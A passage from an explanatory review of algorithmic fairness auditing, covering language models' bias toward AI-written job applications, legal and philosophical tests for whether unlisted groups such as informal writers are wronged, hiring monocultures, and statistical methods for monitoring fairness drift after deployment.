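The evidence from real records is mixed. Wu and Xiao asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 which of two discharged hospital patients to call first. When they replaced each patient's insurer and source of admission with values typical of the other racial group, the choices changed by only 0.2 points on average. They also tested a case where they made Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, a genuine sign of risk. Changing only the insurer, from a private company to Medicaid, then changed the choices by 40 points, although the true rule supported a change of only 10.

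Both standards depend on the outcomes used to set them. The simulation's risk scores are correct by design, but a real audit would have to fit the regression to past records, and any bias in those records would carry over into the standard.

### Text written by language models

People who write their own applications may be another unlisted group. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), models chose between two descriptions of the same product, academic paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model. They mostly chose the model's version. For products described by GPT-4, the models chose GPT-4's text 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose it 36%.

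One possible reason is that models recognise and favour their own writing. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data and found little support for this. On average, models chose their own text only about 2 points more often than their general preferences would predict, a difference that could be due to chance. They seemed to share a preference for AI-written text, whichever model wrote it.

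Language models' preference for their own writing could affect who gets a job. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite 2,245 CVs from before AI writing tools became common. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own CVs. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text, or adding votes from smaller models, reduced the preference by 17% to 63%.

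Those models date from 2024 or earlier. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) used newer ones, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eleven models wrote cover letters for the same candidates, and nine of them scored the letters. Letters from two small models that people can run free on a laptop received the lowest scores. When stronger candidates had letters from a disfavoured model and weaker candidates had letters from a favoured one, up to about 2 in every 25 strong candidates lost their place.

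That effect shrank when the evaluators read the CV as well as the letter, with the most favoured writer's gain falling from 0.45 to 0.12 points on a ten-point scale. AI wrote all the letters, so the study can't show whether the newer models still disadvantage people who write without AI.

The preference does not extend to every kind of text. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave AI-written and student essays almost the same average mark, while AI markers gave the AI-written essays lower marks. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) describes AI-written text counting against university applicants, and reports a large difference in AI use between domestic and international applicants. AI use can therefore indicate where a person comes from, so a preference for or against AI-written text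 could disadvantage a protected group.

A candidate's opinion of AI may also affect a model's hiring decisions. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), most of the models that compared otherwise matching CVs ranked candidates lower if they expressed scepticism about AI, even though the sceptical passages were professional and stressed checking and accountability.

An auditor can test an employer's own system for a preference for AI-written text with CVs that people wrote themselves and AI rewrites of them that add no qualifications. The auditor should compare the facts in each pair before running the test, since a rewrite that turns "helped with budgets" into "managed budgets" changes the experience claimed as well as the style.

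## Judging whether an unlisted group has been wronged

Arcuschin and colleagues found that a language model refused loans more often to people who wrote informally. No discrimination statute mentions writing style, so an auditor who finds this in a lender's model has to judge whether the lender has wronged these people. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about what would make it a wrong.

We can test their answers on a hypothetical lender that receives 10,000 applications, 3,000 of them written in an informal tone. Paired tests show that this tone lowers the chance of approval by 4 percentage points, so about 120 people lose a loan because of how they write.

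### Overlap with a protected group

One answer is that a disadvantage to informal writers counts only if they overlap with a group the law already protects. US statutes take this approach. Swisher explains that even a disparate-impact claim generally has to show a disparity between groups defined by the categories in the statute, so a disadvantage to any other group does not count.

To check for overlap, the auditor needs recorded or imputed membership. Suppose 2,000 of the applicants belong to an ethnic minority and half of them write informally, compared with a quarter of the other 8,000. The gap in approval rates that tone creates between the two groups is

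(0.50 − 0.25) × 4 = 1 point

If the lender approved 60% of the majority and 59% of the minority, the gap would be easy to overlook. The ratio of approval rates would be 0.98, the difference would be less than one standard error, and the mutual information would be below Swisher's proposed ceiling.

Even a perfect overlap check would leave out most of these people, because 80 of the 120 who lose a loan do not belong to the minority. If only overlap matters, the lender owes an explanation to the other 40 but not to these 80, although it refused them all for the same reason. The check also misses protected groups that the auditor cannot measure. Dyslexia, for instance, affects spelling, but lenders rarely record disability.

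### Closed and open lists of grounds

The EU's equality directives contain closed lists of protected grounds, and the Court of Justice has refused to add to them. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, reviews the main cases:

- **Sickness:** In *Chacón Navas* (2006), the Court held that sickness is not the same as disability and is not a ground of its own.
- **Obesity:** In *Kaltoft* (2014), it held that obesity is not a separate ground either, so an obese employee has protection only if the condition amounts to a disability.
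- **Combined grounds:** In *Parris* (2016), a pension scheme paid benefits to a surviving partner only if the couple had married or formed a civil partnership before the member turned 60. David Parris could not have done so, because same-sex couples had no such right at the time. The Court found no discrimination by age or by sexual orientation alone, and refused to recognise a new category combining them.

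*Parris* shows another gap in the overlap check. If informal writers were mostly older members of one ethnic minority, a claim based on age alone and a claim based on ethnicity alone might both fail.

Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights has an open list of protected grounds, which includes sex, race, religion and "other status". The European Court of Human Rights has accepted place of residence as a status in *Carson* (2010), the length of a prison sentence in *Clift* (2010) and HIV infection in *Kiyutin* (2011). In *Clift*, prisoners serving 15 years or more needed a minister's approval for early release, while those with somewhat shorter sentences did not. The Court rejected the argument that a status has to be innate.

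Under that reasoning, writing style could count as a status, but a claimant needs more than a status. The pensioners in *Carson* lost because the Court did not consider people living abroad comparable to residents. Article 14 also applies only in connection with another Convention right, and it binds states, so an informal writer would have a better case against a public body that refused them a benefit than against a private bank that refused them a loan. Wachter doubts that open lists of protected grounds will help much, because courts look for a resemblance to the grounds already listed, and owning a dog or playing video games has little in common with those.

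### When a factor should count as a proxy

If informal writing does overlap with ethnicity, the auditor still has to decide whether that makes it a proxy for ethnicity. Prince and Schwarcz ask whether a factor predicts the outcome only because of its link to a protected trait, and the US Supreme Court asks whether somebody chose it for that link. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson instead considers a factor a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of past discrimination against a protected group.

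These tests give conflicting results. Postcode in a segregated city passes Johnson's test but fails Prince and Schwarcz's, because it also predicts repayment through wealth and income. Membership of an online support group for a genetic disease fails Johnson's test but passes Prince and Schwarcz's.

Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, argues that each test describes a real use of the word "proxy", and that the word's meaning cannot settle which test is correct. The useful question is whether to treat the factor as if it were the protected trait. If so, Hellman calls it a normative proxy, and anyone who uses it must meet the same high standard of justification as for using the trait itself. Some uses may meet that standard, so identifying a normative proxy does not prove that using it is wrong.

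Whether a factor counts as a proxy depends on what it means to treat somebody worse "because of" race. Suppose a manager sincerely tries to ignore race but unconsciously rates a Black applicant lower. This is race discrimination if we consider what caused the lower rating, but not if we consider only the manager's own reasons. Hellman looks at causes, because looking only at reasons would leave almost no proxies in machine learning.

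Whether an unlisted group has been wronged also depends on why the law protects some traits and not others. Hellman argues that sorting people by race or sex is more likely to demean them than sorting them by, say, the first letter of their surname. On this view, a factor is a normative proxy if the protected trait helps cause the factor, the factor affects the decision, and using it sends a similarly demeaning message.

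Hellman counts a degree from Wellesley, a women's college, as a proxy for sex because rejecting its graduates conveys much the same message about women as rejecting women would. A university that favours students whose parents have no degree is not using a proxy for race, even if it adopted the policy to admit more Black and Latino students. Postcode in lending is less clear-cut, but Hellman leans towards counting it as a proxy for race because people associate it with the history of redlining.

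On this view, the auditor should separate applicants who write casually from those who write in African American English. Penalising missing capital letters sends no obvious message about ethnicity, even if minority applicants skip them more often, but penalising features of African American English plausibly does, because many people hear that dialect as a sign of race. Minority applicants penalised for casual writing could still bring an ordinary claim of disparate impact where the law allows one.

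Hellman's test is hard to apply to a penalty that nobody knows about. A public rule against Wellesley graduates insults women, but it is less clear what a hidden weight inside a model means, or to whom. Auditors will also disagree more about social meaning than about approval rates.

### Socially salient groups

In *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen limits group discrimination to socially salient groups, meaning those where perceived membership affects how people treat one another across many areas of life. Groups defined by race or sex clearly qualify, while people who skip capital letters probably don't, though a person's writing can suggest their education and class.

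Refusing loans to informal writers could still be wrong on this view, but the wrong would be inaccuracy or ordinary unfairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that research on the subject covers both comparative and non-comparative complaints. "I would have repaid the loan" is a non-comparative complaint, because it is just as strong whether or not formal writers fared better.

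An auditor can test the model's accuracy by checking whether borrowers who write informally repay as often as it predicts. If they do, the auditor can object only on the grounds of "ordinary unfairness", which is too vague for a lender to know what to change.

Salience can also result from the decisions under review. Swisher borrows the philosopher Ian Hacking's idea of "interactive kinds", categories that change the people placed in them. A borrower whom lenders label subprime pays higher interest, which makes financial trouble more likely. If lenders, landlords and employers all began marking down applicants for informal writing, that trait would affect how people are treated across many areas of life and could become socially salient. An auditor who waited until then would have missed the chance to prevent the harm.

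### Artificial immutability

Wachter wants the law to protect groups formed by algorithms, though she concedes that they fit none of the usual justifications for protection. Owning a dog, for example, is neither an unchangeable trait nor a fundamental choice like religion. Dog owners have no history of oppression, and a model can mark them down without anyone believing they are inferior. There may not even be an identifiable group that fares better. Yet the people marked down can lose the same things as victims of discrimination, such as a job, a home or a loan, and with them the ability to plan their lives.

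Wachter's examples include Dutch insurers that charged more for flats with certain combinations of numbers and letters, such as 4A, and lenders that looked at how fast applicants scrolled through a website and whether they used capital letters.

Wachter argues that a criterion should be stable, transparent, ethically acceptable and linked to the decision by evidence or at least by intuition, so that people can plan. School grades roughly meet this standard, since a pupil who knows that universities look at grades can study harder. Scrolling speed doesn't meet it, because applicants don't know that it counts. They could easily scroll more slowly, but without knowing this, their speed might as well be a fixed trait. Wachter calls this artificial immutability and attributes it to five features of algorithmic groups: opacity, vagueness, instability, involuntariness and invisibility, and the lack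 of a social concept for the group.

Several of these could apply to informal writers. Applicants do not know that tone matters, those who suspect it cannot tell how formal to be, and the next version of the model may score tone differently. But informal writing is an easy category to understand, unlike a group defined by mouse movements or the pixels in a photo. If the lender announced that it preferred formal applications, most people could comply in minutes, and the immutability would largely disappear for them, though not for people with dyslexia or a weak command of the language.

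The theory explains why all 120 people might have a complaint, which the overlap check cannot. However, it covers too much. Wachter says decisions should rest only on characteristics within a person's control, with exceptions such as genuine job requirements. Much of what helps to predict an illness or a loan default is outside people's control, so whether a decision is acceptable would usually depend on the exceptions. Almost any complex model also relies on patterns that applicants cannot see. The theory is therefore better at showing what is wrong with secret criteria than which affected group has the strongest claim.

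### Exclusion by many decision-makers at once

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that a single arbitrary refusal usually wrongs nobody. Suppose a manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces, which is arbitrary because it does not help the manager find good staff. A rejected candidate who objects to this is claiming that the manager owes it to them to pursue the manager's own interests efficiently, and it is hard to see why anyone would owe a stranger that. The candidate has a better complaint if the manager advertised different criteria, or if the rule hides a preference about race or sex.

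But if most employers use the same rule, anyone it misjudges is shut out of a whole area of life. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on that scale needs a justification whether or not the person belongs to a protected group. An arbitrary rule has no such justification, and even when a rule helps employers, their profit may not be enough to justify severe exclusion. The strength of the complaint depends on how many opportunities the person loses and how important those opportunities are.

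Different vendors can produce the same effect if they train their models on the same data. Creel and Hellman cite medical models whose patient data came mostly from California, Massachusetts and New York.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana, Creel and colleagues looked for repeated exclusion in real decisions. They obtained records from pymetrics, which screened job applicants with online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The records covered about 3.4 million applicants, 4.2 million applications, 1,746 positions and 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the models recommended 58% of applicants per position.

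The study first shows that pooling applicants from all positions can hide an overlap with race. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 82 of the 772 with enough data (10.6%) failed the rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, even after they corrected for the number of tests. These positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and those positions received 15% of Asian applicants' applications. These gaps remained even though pymetrics tried to remove them from every model. Only about 40% of applicants had reported their race, so the researchers think they missed some cases.

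The researchers then counted the people whom the models rejected for every position they applied to. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected for all four. If the four decisions were unrelated and each had the average rejection rate of 42%, this would happen only about 3% of the time. Of those who applied to exactly ten, 4% were rejected for all ten, but that is only about 21 of 522 people. The researchers also compared the results with a baseline that accounted for how selective each position was. At every number of applications, rejection everywhere was more common than the baseline predicted.

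Part of the reason is that pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant for most of a year. Also, 42 of the models were used for positions at more than one company.

When the researchers ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. In a simulation where people applied only to positions related to their real choices, they had to send 25 applications before their risk of being rejected everywhere fell below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. Among the actual applicants, 84% sent only one application.

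The study cannot show that the repeated rejections were mistakes, because it had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. It also had no data on employers' final decisions. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, where rejection everywhere was about as common as chance would predict. They suggest that the excess of repeated rejections may therefore be specific to centralised screening. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fictitious CVs were meant to be equally appealing and so gave employers little to agree about. Independent managers would probably agree about many real applicants.

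Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make the more basic objection that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. Suppose three candidates apply to two firms that each hire one person, and every ranking of the candidates is equally likely. Each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out, whether the firms share a ranking (two of the six possible rankings) or each use their own (12 of the 36 possible pairs). They add that getting past the first screen is worth little to somebody who still doesn't get the job. They also find no general reason to expect a shared algorithm to exclude a whole race or sex more often than separate ones would.

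The objection is strong for jobs but weaker for loans, because a lender can often approve everyone above its cut-off. Suppose five lenders each refuse 40% of formal writers and 44% of informal ones. If their decisions are unrelated, all five refuse 1.0% of formal writers and 1.6% of informal ones. If they share a model that always gives the same answer, all five refuse 40% and 44%. Each lender treats the two groups the same way in both cases, but sharing the model widens the gap between the groups' chances of getting no loan at all from 0.6 percentage points to 4.

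As a remedy, Creel and Hellman propose choosing at random between equally good models. In a pool of 1,000 applicants with 10 qualified, one model might find all the qualified applicants except Alice, and another all except Juan. If ten employers all use the first model, Alice never gets an interview. If each employer picks one of the two at random, the chance that all ten reject Alice is 1 in 1,024, and no employer's model makes more mistakes than before.

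### A sequence for reaching a decision

An auditor can draw on all these accounts without choosing between them. For the hypothetical lender, the questions would run as follows:

1. **Overlap:** Does the group overlap with a protected one? Minority applicants are twice as likely to write informally, so the auditor should report the one-point gap under ordinary discrimination law. The other 80 people still need an answer.
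2. **Severity:** How many people lose something, and how important is it? Here, 120 people lose a loan. That matters more if the loan was for a home than if it was for a holiday.
3. **Relevance:** Does tone predict repayment among people with similar incomes, debts and credit histories? Suppose 91% of both formal and informal writers repay. The penalty then does not even serve the lender's interests.
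4. **Control:** Do applicants know that tone counts, and could they change it? Here they do not know. Announcing it would help most of them, but not those who find formal writing difficult.
5. **Repetition:** Would other lenders refuse the same people? The auditor can run the applications through other widely used models and compare the share that all of them refuse with the share expected if their decisions were unrelated. Arcuschin and colleagues found the tone effect in only two of seven models, so many informal writers could probably still borrow elsewhere.
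6. **Alternatives:** Can the lender make equally good decisions without the factor? It could copy income, debts and the purpose of the loan into a form and let the model see only that, then check that its predictions of repayment are no worse.

Given these answers, the lender should stop using tone, because it predicts nothing, applicants do not know it is used, and a form would probably remove it at little cost. The auditor can reach this conclusion without deciding whether informal writers are a protected group, or even a socially salient one.

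The decision is harder if tone helps predict repayment. Suppose only 88% of informal writers repay, and removing tone makes the model slightly less accurate. If only one lender uses tone, and applicants know this and can easily write more formally, the main objection is the overlap with ethnicity. If every major lender uses it and many rejected applicants cannot change how they write, a small gain in accuracy is a poor reason to shut them out of borrowing. The auditor should then recommend removing tone and tell the lender how much accuracy the model would lose.

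## Monitoring for unfairness that appears after deployment

An audit result can go out of date even if nobody changes the system. In the loan example, the gap in approvals was 18 points because 80% of the first group and 20% of the second lived in postcode A, where the model approved 60% of applicants, compared with 30% in the other postcode. If those shares shift to 90% and 10% over two years, the gap grows to (0.90 − 0.10) × 30 = 24 points. The overall approval rate is still 45%, and half of all applicants still come from each postcode.

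This is an example of fairness drift, a change after deployment in how a system's errors or burdens fall on different groups.

### Causes of drift and their signals

The right repair depends on the cause, so a monitor should track more than the gap.

| Cause | In the loan example | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| The population changes | The groups move further apart, and the gap reaches 24 points | The inputs shift within a group |
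| The link between inputs and outcomes changes | A large employer opens in B, and residents become better at repaying than the model predicts | People with the same score repay at a different rate than before |
| The lender updates the model | The new version approves 65% in A and 25% in B, and the gap reaches 24 points | The old and new versions disagree about the same applications |
| People respond to the model | Half of the first group's residents of B apply from a relative's address in A, and the gap reaches 21 points | Values pile up on the favourable side of a rule, and the input predicts repayment less well |
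| Decisions shape later training data | The lender never learns whether the people it refused in B would have repaid | Outcomes in a random sample differ from those in the model's own records |

Many banks would miss the population change in this example. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that the most common monitoring measure in finance is the population stability index. For each value of an input, the index multiplies the change in that value's share by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then adds up the results. Analysts usually treat a total above 0.2 as a significant shift. Here the index for postcode is zero across all applicants and only 0.08 within each group, although the gap has grown by a third.

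A population change and a model update can each raise the gap from 18 points to 24. To tell them apart, the auditor can run the old version of the model on the new applicants. If the gap is still 24 points, the population change caused the increase. If it is 18, the update did. When both happen at once, the gap reaches 32 points. Each change alone accounts for 6 of the 14 added points, and their combination accounts for the other 2. The auditor can make this comparison only if the lender keeps every old version of the model in working order.

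Monitoring only a system's decisions can also miss the burden people take on in response to it. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a college with an exam cut-off. Qualified students who would fall short pay for private lessons to reach it. If the college raises the cut-off, it might admit the same students but make them spend much more on lessons, so the researchers monitor the average amount qualified students spend.

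Feedback through training data is hard to see because the records seem to confirm the model. Suppose two districts have equal numbers of building violations, but a model sends inspectors to the first district 60% of the time. If inspectors find violations in proportion to the time they spend, 60% of the recorded violations will be in the first district, and a model retrained on those records will recommend the same split. Inspecting some randomly chosen buildings would reveal the mistake. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) simulates the opposite kind of feedback, in which attention to a place reduces the number of incidents there in the next period, so neglected places get worse.

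### One valuation system in three housing markets

A study of property tax shows how much a changing population can matter. Cook County, Illinois, taxes homes in proportion to values set by its assessor. For years the assessor set those values too high for cheap homes relative to expensive ones. The county then replaced its local regressions and undocumented manual adjustments with a machine-learning model and richer data. It revalues a third of its territory each year, so the new system reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Assessed values don't change between revaluations.

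In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) divides each home's assessed value by its sale price and measures how the logarithm of that ratio changes with the logarithm of the price. A slope of zero means cheap and expensive homes are assessed at the same fraction of their sale price, while a negative slope means cheap homes are over-assessed relative to expensive ones. In Chicago, the slope was about −0.43 in 2020. At that slope, a home that sells for twice as much as another has an assessment ratio about 26% lower.

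Compared with regions that had not yet received the new system, Chicago's slope rose by 0.216, which removed about half of the over-assessment. The difference between a home and one at twice its price fell to about 14%. In Liu's illustration, this would save the owner of a $200,000 home roughly $660 a year in tax, if the whole adjustment came from lowering that home's assessment. The improvement lasted through the two years studied and remained after owners' appeals.

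The same system had no detectable effect on the slope in either set of suburbs. In the north, the old values were already fairly accurate. The average error there fell from 17.1% to 15.9% after the revaluation, while in Chicago it fell from 40% to 28%.

Assessments in the southern suburbs were about as unfair as Chicago's in 2017, with a slope of −0.46. The slope then moved to −0.38 while the 2017 values were still in force, because cheap homes were gaining value faster than expensive ones. Suppose the county values a $100,000 home at $130,000 and a $400,000 home at $400,000. The cheaper home's price then rises by 50% and the other's by 25%. The assessed values are now 87% and 80% of the market prices, so the cheaper home's relative over-assessment has dropped from 30% to 8%, even though the county changed neither valuation.

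Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. The boom in the cheap neighbourhoods then stalled in 2023, just as the new system arrived. The system had based its values on the price level each neighbourhood had reached, which turned out to be too high where prices had risen fastest. In Chicago, prices in similar neighbourhoods kept rising after the revaluation, so the system undervalued homes there, which helped owners of cheap homes. When Liu compares averages across neighbourhoods, about half of the difference between Chicago and the south comes from the market's earlier correction and half from the level of the new values.

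The estimated gain in Chicago is large, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker because only three regions received the system. Liu's preferred test gives a p-value of 0.03 when it accounts for neighbourhoods' racial composition and 0.08 when it does not. A stricter test that reassigns the reform among the three regions cannot give a p-value below one in three. The county also introduced the model, the data and new procedures together, so the gain reflects their combined effect.

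An auditor who studied only the southern suburbs might have concluded that the model was useless, and one who studied only Chicago might have expected the same gain everywhere. It makes sense to measure the gap for several years before and after an update. Liu also suggests tracking the ratio of assigned value to market value for cheap and expensive segments, and starting a full audit when the two ratios diverge. The study does not test whether this works better than auditing on fixed dates, the usual legal approach.

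Some homes sell for unusually little because the owner is in a hurry, so they look cheap and their ratio makes them look over-assessed. This makes the slope somewhat negative even if every valuation is right on average. For monitoring, a change in the slope is therefore more informative than its distance from zero.

### Ten years of surgical predictions

Hospitals already watch for model drift across the whole population. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, one sepsis model sent 43% more alerts than before, and its users temporarily disabled it. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) cite that case and ask whether models can also drift differently for different groups. Liu credits them with introducing the term "fairness drift", although *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* had already used it in 2022.

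Researchers trained models on operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, without using race as an input. They then tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The data covered 1.74 million surgical cases. The researchers left one version of each model unchanged and updated the other whenever its predicted risks stopped matching the actual rates in the whole population.

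The unchanged pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but it fell faster for Black patients. Only about 2% of patients got pneumonia, so most of the errors were false warnings. Updating the model improved its accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap that had opened between them.

The accuracy gap between men and women grew in all three unchanged models. Updates returned the gap almost to its starting level for readmission, slowed its growth for deaths and made no difference for pneumonia. An organisation therefore can't assume that updating its model will also repair a fairness problem.

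The gap between two groups can also shrink because a model gets worse for one of them. The unchanged pneumonia model's predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about the same for women, so the two groups' results grew more alike. Updating the model mainly improved predictions for men, which kept the gap from closing. The updates were aimed at the whole population, and they probably helped men more because men accounted for 91% of the cases. A monitoring report should therefore show each group's results alongside the difference between them.

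Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They examined many measures without correcting for the number of comparisons, though they used a stricter significance level of 1%. The general finding that gaps can move in either direction is more reliable than any single trend.

### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

The obvious way to monitor a gap is to test it every month and raise an alarm when the p-value falls below 5%. But even if the model is fair, the chance of at least one false alarm in 24 independent monthly tests is

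1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

Each month, the auditor could instead test all the data collected so far. Successive tests then share most of their data, which lowers the chance of a false alarm over two years to about 26%. But the chance keeps growing, and a false alarm is certain if the auditor continues for long enough.

One remedy is to halve the significance level after every test, starting at 2.5%. The total chance of a false alarm then stays below 5%, but the tenth test needs a p-value below 0.00005. A serious problem that begins in the tenth month could therefore take a long time to detect.

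Commercial tools often evaluate each period separately. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, describes an Amazon service that recalculates fairness measures on a schedule and sends an alert when the confidence interval for one period falls outside an allowed range. A measure that stays slightly outside that range for a year might never trigger an alert.

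### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart adds up small excesses over time. Factories have long used such charts to notice when a machine slowly goes out of adjustment. To monitor fairness, the auditor sets a limit for the gap and a little slack, and updates a running total each period:

new total = max(0, old total + gap − limit − slack)

Narla uses a limit of 0.10, slack of 0.01 and an alarm when the total passes 0.10. If the gap stays at 0.13, each period adds 0.13 − 0.11 = 0.02 to the total. The total reaches 0.10 in the fifth period and 0.12 in the sixth, which sets off the alarm. A gap of 0.25 triggers it immediately, while a steady gap of 0.11 never does. Because the total cannot fall below zero, years of good results cannot offset a new problem.

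Measured gaps fluctuate, so these settings do not guarantee a particular false-alarm rate. Suppose 500 people from each group apply every month, the lender approves about half, and the true gap is exactly 0.10. The chart will raise a false alarm about once every five years. With 100 people from each group, it will raise one about every nine months.

Noise is even more misleading if the chart ignores which group is ahead. With 20 people from each group a month, a model that treats both groups identically will show an average gap of about 13 points, because random differences in either direction count as positive. The chart will eventually raise a false alarm.

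There is little evidence that these charts work for monitoring fairness. Narla tested one only on simulated drift. In simulations of 16 diseases, *KAISEN* found that false alarms and missed changes depended far more on which random set of patients the chart monitored than on the disease. An alarm level that works at one hospital may therefore fail at another. An auditor can choose a level for each site by replaying its past decisions in random order many times and counting how often the chart raises an alarm.

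### Auditing by betting

Some newer tests let an auditor check the results after every decision and stop at any time. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes one in terms of a gambler who bets that the model is unfair.

The gambler starts with $1. In each round, the auditor takes one new applicant from each group and compares the model's decisions. Suppose the gambler stakes 30% of the money on the first group doing better. If the model approves only the applicant from the first group, the money grows by 30%. If it approves only the one from the second group, the money shrinks by 30%. If both get the same decision, nothing changes. In general,

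new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (first decision − second decision)]

where approval counts as 1, refusal counts as 0, and λ is the stake. A negative stake is a bet on the second group.

If both groups have the same approval rate, wins and losses are equally likely and the game is fair. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped at $20 would have more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The auditor can declare the model unfair as soon as the wealth reaches $20, and the chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5% no matter how often anyone checks.

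In the loan example, the approval rates are 54% and 36%. With a 30% stake, the gambler would typically need about 95 pairs of applicants to reach $20. If the rates were 50% and 47%, the gambler would need about 3,300 pairs, even with the best stake.

The method of Chugg and colleagues starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it after each round, up to a maximum of 50%, because the auditor does not know the best stake in advance. The auditor must fix each stake before seeing the next decisions. If sampling is uneven, for example because an organisation collects more data from some regions than from others, the auditor can reweight the decisions, though the test will then take longer.

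Few organisations aim for a gap of exactly zero, so the auditor can test whether the gap exceeds a tolerance, such as 10 points. To do this, the auditor subtracts 0.10 from the difference in each round and bets half the money on each group being ahead by more than 10 points. The auditor stops when either bet has grown to 40 times its starting value. In the loan example, this takes about 560 pairs instead of 95, because the gap exceeds the tolerance by only 8 points.

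Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. Without a correction, the ordinary tests raised far too many false alarms. The halving correction kept false alarms down in most experiments, but the corrected tests usually took longer than betting to detect unfairness. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. Even the corrected tests raised too many false alarms in some runs, because they assume that the order of the data does not matter. The betting method stayed within its false-alarm limit.

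Betting can detect a gap that opens after deployment, but it is guaranteed to do so only if the gap persists. If a model disadvantages one group for a month and then recovers, the gambler's wealth may never reach $20. A gambler who lost money before the gap opened also needs time to win it back.

Starting a new bet every month avoids carrying old losses forward but weakens the guarantee against false alarms. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) uses restarts to monitor models that predict which homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. One of its restarted tests averages at most one false alarm every 20 months, whereas a single bet has at most a 5% chance of ever raising one. An organisation that investigates every alarm could accept the first guarantee, but a regulator who fines companies would probably want the second.

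Xu's study also shows how to separate drift in the number of early repayments from drift in which loans are repaid early, by monitoring each separately. When interest rates fall, more people refinance, so the number can rise well above the prediction even if the model still identifies the right people. In data from 2016 to 2025, the monitor for the number raised an alarm both for a model retrained every year and for one left unchanged. The main test for a weaker link between scores and outcomes raised no alarm for either model, although a more sensitive test detected a weakening in the unchanged model in 2018.

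The study did not compare groups, but an auditor could run both monitors within each group. If defaults rise equally in both groups while the ranking still works, the lender may only need to correct the predicted level. If the ranking gets worse in one group, the lender should investigate the inputs.

### Runtime monitors

A betting test gives an alarm, but an organisation will usually also want to know the size of the gap. Henzinger and colleagues build monitors that estimate the gap, with a margin of error, after each decision. In their experiments, each update took less than a millisecond. A bank can use a monitor to track the gap in approvals among all applicants or only among those who would repay.

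A pointwise 95% guarantee means that the margin has a 95% chance of containing the true gap on any single date chosen in advance. A uniform 95% guarantee means that the margin has a 95% chance of containing the true gap on all dates at once, including future ones. Someone who watches the monitor and acts when it first looks bad needs the uniform guarantee because, as with repeated ordinary tests, each check adds another chance of a false alarm.

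The extra protection makes the estimate somewhat less precise. With 1,000 applicants from each group and approval rates near 50%, the ordinary margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points either way. With a common method that remains valid at all times, it is about 6.8 points.

These monitors assume that the probabilities behind the decisions stay constant, so they are better at revealing that a stable system is unfair than at detecting drift. If a gap is zero for 18 months and 20 points for the next six, the average over all the data is only 5 points, so the auditor should also run a monitor that covers only recent decisions. When a monitor receives data on only part of the process, for instance because credit scores are missing, it also requires an assumption about how quickly the influence of the system's past fades.

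Setting up such a monitor takes some programming. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) offers a language for writing fairness measures concisely and a live chart of the values behind them. A fixed set of cases is often enough to check a model update. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) feeds such cases to a model one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. An employer that rents a language model could run such a test whenever the vendor changes versions, and occasionally in between in case of unannounced changes.

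### When outcomes arrive late

A lender may wait a year or more to find out whether a borrower repays. During that time, the auditor can monitor approval rates, inputs and scores by group, but can't tell whether the model's mistakes are falling more heavily on one group.

Solozobov tested how well such indirect signals detect changes, using about 590,000 card transactions and simulated delays of 30 to 180 days. A combination of signals detected every change that affected the inputs, but it detected nothing when the link between inputs and fraud changed and the inputs looked the same. No statistical method can find that kind of change from the inputs alone, in any dataset, because the inputs contain no trace of it. The perfect detection rate for the other changes may not carry over to real use, because the experiment used artificial drift in one dataset.

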